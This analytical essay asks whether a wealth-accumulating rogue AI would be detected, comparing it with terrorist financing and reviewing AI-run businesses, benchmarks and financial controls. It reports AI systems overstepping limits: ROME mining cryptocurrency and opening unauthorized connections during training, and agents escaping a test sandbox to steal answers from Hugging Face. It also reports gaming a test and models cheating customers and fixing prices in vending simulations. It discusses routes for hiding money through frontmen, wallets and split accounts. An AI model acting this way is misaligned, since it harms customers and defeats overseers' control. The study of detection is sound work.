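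Reports of the shop's results conflict. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quotes Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as saying that Luna "is making a profit". But *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, an article for shop owners that draws on news reports, puts total revenue at only $2,000. Both could be true if Backlund meant the margin on goods sold, before rent and wages. Either way, the shop had spent far more of its owners' money than it had earned. Backlund also suggests that Luna can do each task but lacks some strategic element.

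### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent holds at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000.

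Models have improved but remain far below the human estimate. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives earlier results of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a newer test, several models ran competing machines on the same simulated street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026). That is about 18 percent of the human estimate, but competition may have lowered the balance, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other figures.

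The models made some of this money by cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". In a version with competitors, it agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water. In the August test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The models mistreated customers and rivals in pursuit of the goal that the testers had set, but they did not keep money from the people in charge, and the simulation gives a model no obvious reason to do that.

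### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can do work that human freelancers have sold. Nobody paid the agents. The index calculates "dollars earned" from what human professionals charged for the projects that an agent completed to an acceptable standard.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, video and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a human 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

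The best agent at launch in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. These were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or about 1.2 percent, so most were cheaper projects. Common failures included corrupt files, unfinished work and eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results:

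| System | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates the last three results to July 2026. It and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both report 16.1 percent for Fable 5, slightly above the figure the Center for AI Safety now publishes. The newer models also had better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools, so part of the gain may be due to the scaffolding.

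If the projects that Fable 5 completed were of average value, they would be worth about $22,700. If they were as cheap, relative to the average, as the ones Manus completed, they would be worth about $10,900. Earning either sum would take more than the index measures. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and an agent would also have to find its own clients. They recruited freelancers with verified Upwork accounts, and an AI would probably need such an account in some person's name to get paid there. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on this and similar tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well-defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do the whole job.

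### Simulated theft from smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, the shared public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions. It can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically under rules in its code. If the code has a flaw, a thief may be able to take the money without deceiving a person or getting past a bank.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic and the research training program MATS, tested how much AI agents could steal by exploiting smart contracts. They gathered 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and gave each agent 60 minutes to attack a copy on a simulated blockchain. Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

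Some of the models' training data might have included accounts of these attacks, so Xiao and colleagues also did a separate count of only the attacks that took place after the training data ended. In that count, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took at most $4.6 million, 92 percent of it from two contracts.

All these contracts were known to have been exploited, which makes stealing from them easier. The researchers therefore ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, leaving $218. An attacker independently used one of the flaws four days later to take about $1,000, confirming that it was real.

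The simulated sums have since risen. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, repeated the test with 12 attacks reported after January 1, 2026. Given eight tries at each, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That rate is fragile because a few rich contracts can dominate the total. Xiao and colleagues had found that revenue depended mainly on how much money a contract held. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the search for unknown flaws, which is closer to what a thief would have to do. Neither test covers whether a thief could keep and spend the money.

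### The model that mined cryptocurrency

ROME, an open-source model for writing code and carrying out multi-step tasks, mined cryptocurrency without permission during its training, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' technical report. Mining means using computers to do the calculations that keep some blockchains running, in return for new coins. The developers were training ROME by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. ROME ran its code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it away from other systems.

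Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI model. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, when the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs recorded it starting the steps that led to the traffic.

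A security alarm exposed the mining. The developers write that the mining diverted computing power from training and raised costs, but they don't report that anyone noticed the extra cost or that a bill or payment helped reveal it. The firewall showed suspicious traffic, but the developers needed the training records to connect that traffic to the model.

The tasks neither asked for nor required mining. The developers call the mining one of the "instrumental side effects" of training a model to use tools. "Instrumental" usually describes something that helps to reach another goal, but they don't explain how mining would have helped with the tasks. Their account doesn't say how long the mining lasted, how many coins it produced or where any coins went, so the mining may have earned nothing. It also doesn't quote the logs, so outsiders can't tell whether the model deliberately set out to mine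 or ran software that happened to do so.

The developers report that the model also opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened their control over it. They present this and the mining as separate findings. Marino and Juels (2025), however, write in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that an agent developed by Alibaba researchers opened hidden connections "in order to mine crypto". The developers' report doesn't support that motive, which would make the incident look much more like a plan to get money.

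The developers responded by adding safety examples to the training data. They built tasks that included a tempting but unsafe option, such as a coding job in which changing protected system files looks like a shortcut, and trained the model on examples of the safe choice.

### How an AI can hold money

The law generally doesn't let an AI own property, so the simplest way for one to handle money is through an account in the name of a person or company. Luna could spend with a card, but the money belonged to the business. Marino and Juels list several products that let agents buy things for customers through existing card networks or bank accounts. The bank has identified the account holder and can stop a payment or, in many cases, reverse it. An AI that wanted a bank account its overseers didn't know about would need a frontman or a false identity.

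Any program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification. The wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, one that produces a public address for receiving money and one that authorizes payments from it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offers a toolkit that gives AI agents wallets, and Marino and Juels point out that a capable agent could also build its own tools from public software. Some projects also run the agent itself on a decentralized network, where there may be no single operator who can shut it down.

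Agents with wallets have already gained and lost large sums. Someone gave an agent called Terminal of Truths a wallet containing a novelty token, and promotion of the token raised the holding's value to more than $1 million. This is the largest holding among the real-money cases here, but the agent's operator had allowed it to have the wallet. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a tip of about $100. An attacker tricked a third, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 in cryptocurrency. A bank might have reversed the last two payments, but blockchain transactions are generally final.

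Companies are also building payment systems for agents. One open standard, x402, lets a website charge an agent in *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. A group of payment companies has introduced another, the Agent Payments Protocol, which covers stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies. These systems make it easier for an agent to buy something without a person completing the purchase, but they don't by themselves determine who owns the money or who is responsible for how the agent uses it.

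Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency creates new kinds of AI harm because nobody can easily block a payment, reverse it or identify who made it. They give the hypothetical example of an agent that raises money through ordinary trading, which would be inconspicuous among everyone else's trades, and then spends it on compute for cyberattacks. They acknowledge that exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often check identities, some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and most blockchains make every transaction public, but they think users can get around many of these controls, as money launderers already do.

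Marino and Juels's claim that the danger is new seems partly right. Hamas hid the ownership of its companies without cryptocurrency, but it needed people to hold the shares, and those people could confess. An AI with a cryptocurrency wallet could hold money with no human accomplice, at least until it tried to buy something sold only to identified customers. Marino and Juels note that a compute supplier that accepts cryptocurrency might not know that its customer is an AI.

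Proposed safeguards include limits on agents' spending, wallets that need a human's signature, and monitoring for patterns typical of automated transactions. Limits and signatures protect only the money that overseers know about. They would not have stopped ROME, which was using its developers' chips and had no budget to limit.

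## Whether a wealth-accumulating AI would resemble an organization or a small cell

The argument that a wealth-accumulating AI would come to resemble a financing organization has four premises:

1. Its aims would cost far more than an attack does.
2. To make and spend that much, it would need lasting dealings with banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, cloud providers and frontmen.
3. Size and persistence lead to exposure.
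4. Exposure leads to a stop.

Even if a wealth-accumulating AI would resemble a large organization, that might not help anyone stop it. Hamas's investment portfolio was large and long-lasting, and the governments that found it left it alone for years. Most of this argument is conjecture because there is no public record of such an AI. The terrorist cases show only what happened when people took similar steps.

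### What its aims would cost

An attack cell can stop raising money once it has enough for the attack. The 2005 London bombers spent less than £8,000. But an AI has to pay for computing for as long as it runs. Suppose an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour. Running one all year would cost $17,520, more than the London bombings cost, and a large model needs many chips at once.

Some writers expect AI agents to pay such bills themselves. *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, takes the term *self-sovereign* from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. A self-sovereign agent decides what to do, buys its own compute, can move between computer providers and adapts as conditions change. The essay predicts that such agents will exist "sooner or later" and that some will also be rogue.

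*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that systems with very different final goals will seek some of the same things, because those things help with almost any goal. It follows that AI agents would want money, but not how much. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, a 2026 essay on whether AI agents should hold assets, describes an agent that only wants to read Proust and needs only enough compute to do so. Such an agent would look like a person living quietly on a small income, and so would an AI that meant to carry out one act of sabotage.

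The main objection to the premise is that an AI might use its capabilities or stolen compute in place of money. An AI that can write its own software doesn't have to hire programmers. ROME, the model that mined cryptocurrency during training, used its developers' chips without paying for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. They ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, so they didn't pay for compute either.

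The owner of stolen compute may notice the loss, and anything an AI wants built or moved in the physical world will probably cost money. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* argues that if many capable agents sell their work, they will push down what it earns and push up the price of compute. So the premise that an AI would need to accumulate wealth seems right for one with large ambitions in the physical world. It is much less certain for one that works only on computers, and nobody knows which kind is more likely.

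### Whether growth requires lasting dealings

The people who own chips, electricity and data centers want ordinary money for them. An AI might hold cryptocurrency, or even a currency issued by AI agents, but to buy these things it would have to exchange its holdings for money the owners accept. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes wealth held outside the ordinary financial system as "in many ways, trapped", because its holder can't buy property with it, enforce a contract or leave it safely with a bank. On this view, even if an AI earned money in private, someone would see it spend the money.

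Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, makes a stronger claim in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*. He argues that an escaped AI would have to hide, improve itself and accumulate resources, and that these tasks conflict. Training a better version of itself takes a lot of compute, which makes the AI easier to notice, but if it doesn't improve, it has no advantage over other AIs. Gathering money, allies and robots also makes it more visible and distracts it from improving itself. He calls a rogue AI "just another AI startup with additional burdens", since it also has to hide its owners and its final goals.

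Turchin cites no case, and he accepts that an AI could plan separate periods for hiding, improving and accumulating. He concludes that this would take longer than for an AI with unlimited access to compute, and that the delay would matter because other AI projects are competing with the AI. If he is right, the conflict between these goals slows a hidden AI more than it exposes it.

An AI might instead spread its money over many small accounts with legal income. Each would then look like a self-financed cell, and Oftedal found the finances of one such cell nearly impossible to recognize. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional scenario that branches off *AI 2027*, describes something similar. In it, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026, and 70 percent of them focus on earning money. They spend most of their income on more computing power, and some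 goes to the people who launched and first funded them. November 2026 has now arrived, and nothing on that scale is publicly known.

Splitting up has drawbacks, however. Cells are hard to trace to one another only while they share nothing, and one AI's accounts would have at least the AI in common. Bank accounts also need identified holders, so a thousand of them would require either a thousand people or a smaller number whose names each appear on many accounts. And if the money is never combined, the AI can't buy anything that requires a large sum in one place. This last limit matters less for compute than it would for a factory, because compute can also be bought in small amounts.

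### Exposure without talk or papers

In the terrorist cases, wiretaps, informants and captured papers did more to expose the large organizations than their size did. An AI has no relatives or cellmates and doesn't need to meet anyone in person. If investigators found large organizations mainly through what people said and wrote down, an AI that left no such evidence might stay hidden at any size.

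An AI might also need less paperwork than a terrorist organization. Shapiro and Siegel attributed terrorists' expense forms to leaders who couldn't trust their middlemen. An AI that worked through copies of itself might not have that problem. This is a guess, because copies can differ in what they know and have been doing, so one may not be able to rely on another.

Present-day AI agents, though, leave a lot of writing behind. A language model doesn't by itself remember its last task, so an agent carries its memories and instructions from one session to the next in stored text. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* gives the example of OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an agent on their own machine. Each agent is governed by a text file called "Soul", whose default text includes an instruction to tell the user if the agent changes the file. ROME's developers connected the mining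 to their model by reading its logs. An organization of such agents could produce far more readable records than al-Qaeda's accountant did, but investigators would need access to the computers holding them.

Copies of one model also behave alike, so an investigator who understood one might recognize the others. In Anthropic's shop, the manager agent shared many of the blind spots of the agent it supervised. But if millions of people use a model, the same likeness could hide a copy working for itself among the copies working for customers. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, from November 2026, describes a version of this problem. Websites are getting better at identifying AI agents but often can't tell whom an agent is acting for, and many users of the same agent look identical.

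Frontmen can talk, as two of Hamas's nominal shareholders did under Saudi interrogation. An AI that paid people to hold its accounts would depend on their silence, but they could reveal only what they knew. Someone who thought he was working for an investor who wanted privacy would have no more to report than the relatives who ordered parts for the Abedi brothers in Manchester.

Cloud providers keep records of their customers. A reader objected to Turchin that secret training runs aren't difficult, since nobody outside Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, two young AI companies, knows the details of their runs. Turchin conceded the point but answered that the companies' data center suppliers presumably know whom they sell to. He is probably right, but such records are mainly useful for tracing a customer whom someone already suspects. They seldom prompt the first suspicion, which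 in the terrorist cases usually came from a person.

This is the weakest of the four premises. The main point in its favor is that an AI, unlike a terrorist, has a developer that knows it well. While the AI runs on its developer's machines, the developer can read its logs and cut its power. Hyperdimensional notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not copy their parameters (the numbers that make up the model) elsewhere or try to get replacement compute. An AI that did both would no longer be supervised by the only people who knew it well.

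### Eight years is a long time for money that doubles

The FBI secretly recorded the Holy Land Foundation's leaders in October 1993, and the Treasury closed the charity in December 2001, about eight years later. If investigators found an AI when it had $10,000, and its money doubled every six months, it would take about five years to reach $12.4 million, the sum that prosecutors charged in the Holy Land Foundation case. If investigators took eight years to stop it, the AI would have $655 million by then, more than the Treasury's estimate for Hamas's whole portfolio.

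The result depends heavily on how fast the money grows:

| Time to double | $10,000 becomes $12.4 million after | Balance after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 years | $43 trillion |
| 6 months | 5.1 years | $655 million |
| 1 year | 10.3 years | $2.6 million |
| 2 years | 20.6 years | $160,000 |

The top row ends at an unrealistic $43 trillion, more than any country produces in a year. Growth always slows at some point. Even doubling every six months means quadrupling every year, and no AI-run business is known to have kept that up for five years. One such business, Andon Market in San Francisco, had spent much more than it took in. If the AI's money doubled once a year, a government as slow as the American one was in the 1990s would still step in before the AI had a quarter of the charged sum.

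The example may also favor investigators because hardly anyone would notice an AI with $10,000. If they found it at $1 million, still doubling every six months, it would pass $12.4 million in under two years. The Lebanese Canadian Bank case went fairly quickly by comparison, with probably less than four years between when agents discovered the bank and when the Treasury acted, but that would also be too slow.

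The old delays may not recur. Supporting Hamas was legal until 1995, terrorist financing was a low priority before September 2001, and Israeli leaders thought Hamas preferred governing to fighting. None of these reasons applies to an AI, although governments could find new ones, such as not wanting to damage a successful company. Private firms can also act without a court or a sanctions list. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that from July 8, 2026, Anthropic may ask the holders of some accounts it has flagged but not banned for a selfie and a scan of a passport or driver's license, as part of an appeal. A cloud provider that distrusted a customer could likewise suspend the account in days.

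Suspending one account may not be enough. When the Lebanese Canadian Bank closed, Joumaa's network moved its business to exchange houses it already knew. An AI that can run on several providers' machines, as in Song's definition, could lose one provider and keep running on the others. Acting quickly can also do harm. The American government closed Al-Barakaat within weeks of September 11, cut off families in Somalia and never proved its case. If authorities moved that fast against AI-run accounts, they would probably freeze those of some honest businesses that had only given an agent a budget.

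### Small at first, larger later

Whether a wealth-accumulating AI would resemble a cell or an organization may depend on how far it had grown. An AI that started with a few thousand dollars would look like a cell whatever it planned to become, and it would need banks, suppliers and helpers only as it grew. It would probably be most likely to be detected while it was growing from one into the other.

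The discovery formula used earlier, in which every link carries the same yearly risk, supports this. Suppose the AI's links double every six months. Discovery is most likely when its yearly rate equals the growth rate of the links, about 1.39 per year, because before then there are fewer links to notice, and long after it someone has almost certainly found the AI already. At the invented risk of 2 percent per link per year, the two rates are equal at 69 links. An AI that began with four links would have 69 after about two years, and the chance that someone had found it by then would be about 61 percent. If its money had grown in step with its links, from $10,000, it would hold around $170,000 at that point.

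Faster growth raises the number of links at which discovery is likeliest. If links doubled every three months, that number would be 139, so investigators would typically find a fast-growing AI when it was bigger. A higher risk per link lowers the number. At 27 percent, the rough figure drawn from Kaplan's work on American terror plots, discovery would be likeliest at about five links, when the AI had hardly begun to grow. These numbers are only as reliable as the invented rates behind them, and an AI that took more care as it grew would not follow the formula.

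A wealth-accumulating AI may also have trouble growing from the scale of a small cell to that of an organization because it would have to deal with strangers. Its first large contract, first human helper and first big exchange of cryptocurrency for dollars would all involve people who have no history with it and some reason to ask about it. After several years of prompt payment, they would be less likely to ask.

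The Holy Land Foundation fits this picture fairly well. The FBI found the charity while it was still fairly small, and most of its growth happened while agents were listening in. Detecting an AI while it is still growing would be much less useful if it were stopped as late as the charity was.

### Compute purchases as a warning sign

A chemical supplier exposed Khalid Aldawsari because his order differed from what its other customers bought. Sellers of compute might spot an AI in the same way, and they would have more chances. Aldawsari placed only a few orders, but an AI pays for compute as long as it runs. If each monthly bill had a 1 percent chance of making a provider ask questions, the chance of this happening within five years would be about 45 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because a provider will worry less about a customer who has already paid fifty bills.

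The bigger difficulty is that the purchase is ordinary. Many companies rent chips to run language models, and an AI renting chips to run itself would be buying the same thing for the same technical purpose. A provider would therefore have to notice something about the customer, as a bank must, and banks have rarely recognized small plots from their customers' payments.

The seller must also be willing to report what it notices. In Ånestrand's story, a cloud provider sees several accounts making large purchases with cryptocurrency for unusually heavy workloads and realizes that a highly capable AI may be behind them. It expects the authorities to confiscate the AI without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the AI and sells access to it. In a real case, the Lebanese Canadian Bank's managers did something similar when they kept an exchange house as a customer despite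 warnings from their own staff. The freight company in Texas had less reason to stay silent because it stood to lose only one package.

### Identity checks on cloud customers in 2026

*Know your customer* rules require a business to identify its customers. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that they are best known from banking, where governments use them against money laundering and terrorist financing. The proposal to extend them to cloud computing would therefore apply a method that already has a track record in the terrorist cases.

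The United States apparently still has no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024, but only for foreign customers. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database that tracks such rules, lists no step after the public consultation closed in April 2024. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary, providers would have to collect information including names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify foreigners who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. The proposal would not cover an AI whose accounts were in an American's name.

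The rules that did take effect in 2026 are about China. In January, the US government made exports of certain advanced chips there conditional on the buyer screening its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further with a rule on chips that foreign companies use remotely. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computers in third countries. Its earlier guidance had treated renting out computing capacity as outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

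The November rule took effect on November 19. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply a data center that they know provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip, renting them all year would cost about $13 million, more than the total charged in the Holy Land Foundation case. The rule does not target AI customers as such, and a small one would be far below its threshold.

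One part of the rule might be useful as a model. A supplier must find out how a foreign data center screens its customers. If the data center can't or won't explain, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Banks mostly report customers only after something suspicious turns up, whereas this rule treats a lack of information as a warning, which would suit monitoring a customer whose payments all look normal.

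Even strict identity checks only establish that a person or company stands behind an account, so a frontman with a real passport would pass. But investigators who had found one of the AI's accounts could look for others in his name, as they did with bank accounts after September 11. Identity checks would therefore probably help far more with tracing than with raising the first suspicion, which is roughly what they have done in banking.

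In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, proposes borrowing from the law of the sea, under which a ship is open to enforcement simply because it has no nationality. Providers could likewise refuse any agent that can't show a registration. She considers compute the clearest place to begin, but concedes that some providers won't comply and some hardware is privately owned, so the system would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

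*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues against broad identity requirements in the AI industry because they would burden speech, innovation and privacy. Using cybersecurity as its example, it questions whether regulators or AI companies could separate especially risky work from routine work. The same objection is stronger for chip rental, because even a risky customer is doing something routine.

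### Wealth gathered in the open

An AI might hold its money openly, in a legal company that pays its taxes, publishes its accounts and is owned by a real person with a valid passport. Everyone could see the wealth without recognizing what it was for.

The AI's owner might be deceived or might be a partner. Turchin thinks that the main competitor of an AI in hiding would be one that pretends to be completely aligned with its owner's wishes and strikes a bargain with the head of a large AI company. Each would help the other gain power, and the AI would eventually get rid of the owner. Because it would not need to hide, it could train openly on as much compute as its owner could buy. Turchin suggests that people could recognize the start of this when billionaires tell the public that they want superintelligence, that its risks are acceptable and that rival projects are irresponsible. This test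 can't distinguish such a bargain from sincere belief, since a billionaire who believed all of this would say the same things.

Such an AI counts as wealth-accumulating if its owner is wrong about its purposes, even though he signed every document himself. If he understands and shares its purposes, it does not count, because it is gathering money with an overseer's approval, and the danger comes from him as much as from the AI.

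In early summer 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them, which would remove the need for a human owner. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that an AI has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison, so nobody could hold it accountable. Milei answered that an agent that values its survival or its resources would fear bankruptcy and confiscation. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, which reports the exchange, finds some merit in using money as a restraint but doesn't expect it to improve the behavior of a malicious agent. Meanwhile, legislators in several US states have introduced bills that would bar AI from legal personhood.

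Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think that banning AIs from owning property could make matters worse. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that an AI with goals of its own and no lawful way to pursue them would do best to disempower people before they shut it down. With Yonathan Arbel, they also propose an "algorithmic corporation", which would hold an AI's resources and prove its identity with a cryptographic key, but would still need a human owner on record. If staying registered were an AI's best chance of keeping its money, more AIs might stay visible to the authorities, but this assumes that an AI couldn't do just as well through a second, unregistered channel.

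Ordinary business is already moving partway toward the open company. Andon Market's owners gave an AI a corporate card and a lease. Biometric Update cites a survey in which 95 percent of European financial providers said they planned to support applications started by authorized AI agents. As more businesses let agents handle money with permission, an agent with money will attract less notice.

Financial controls could do almost nothing about an AI that openly ran a company for an owner who wrongly believed it was serving them, because the income would be legal, the owner would be known and the payments would match the business. If anything exposed the AI, it would probably be evidence of its purpose, such as its logs, its developer's tests or the account of an employee who noticed that the company's decisions did not serve the owner. In the Holy Land Foundation case, too, the payments were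 public and the evidence of purpose came from private conversations.

An open company could also lose its human supervision without anyone doing anything wrong. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* raises the possibility that a person sets up an agent, means to supervise it, and then dies or disappears. If the agent ran a company, it might go on paying its staff and compute bills, and its bank would see no difference until someone asked the owner for a signature.
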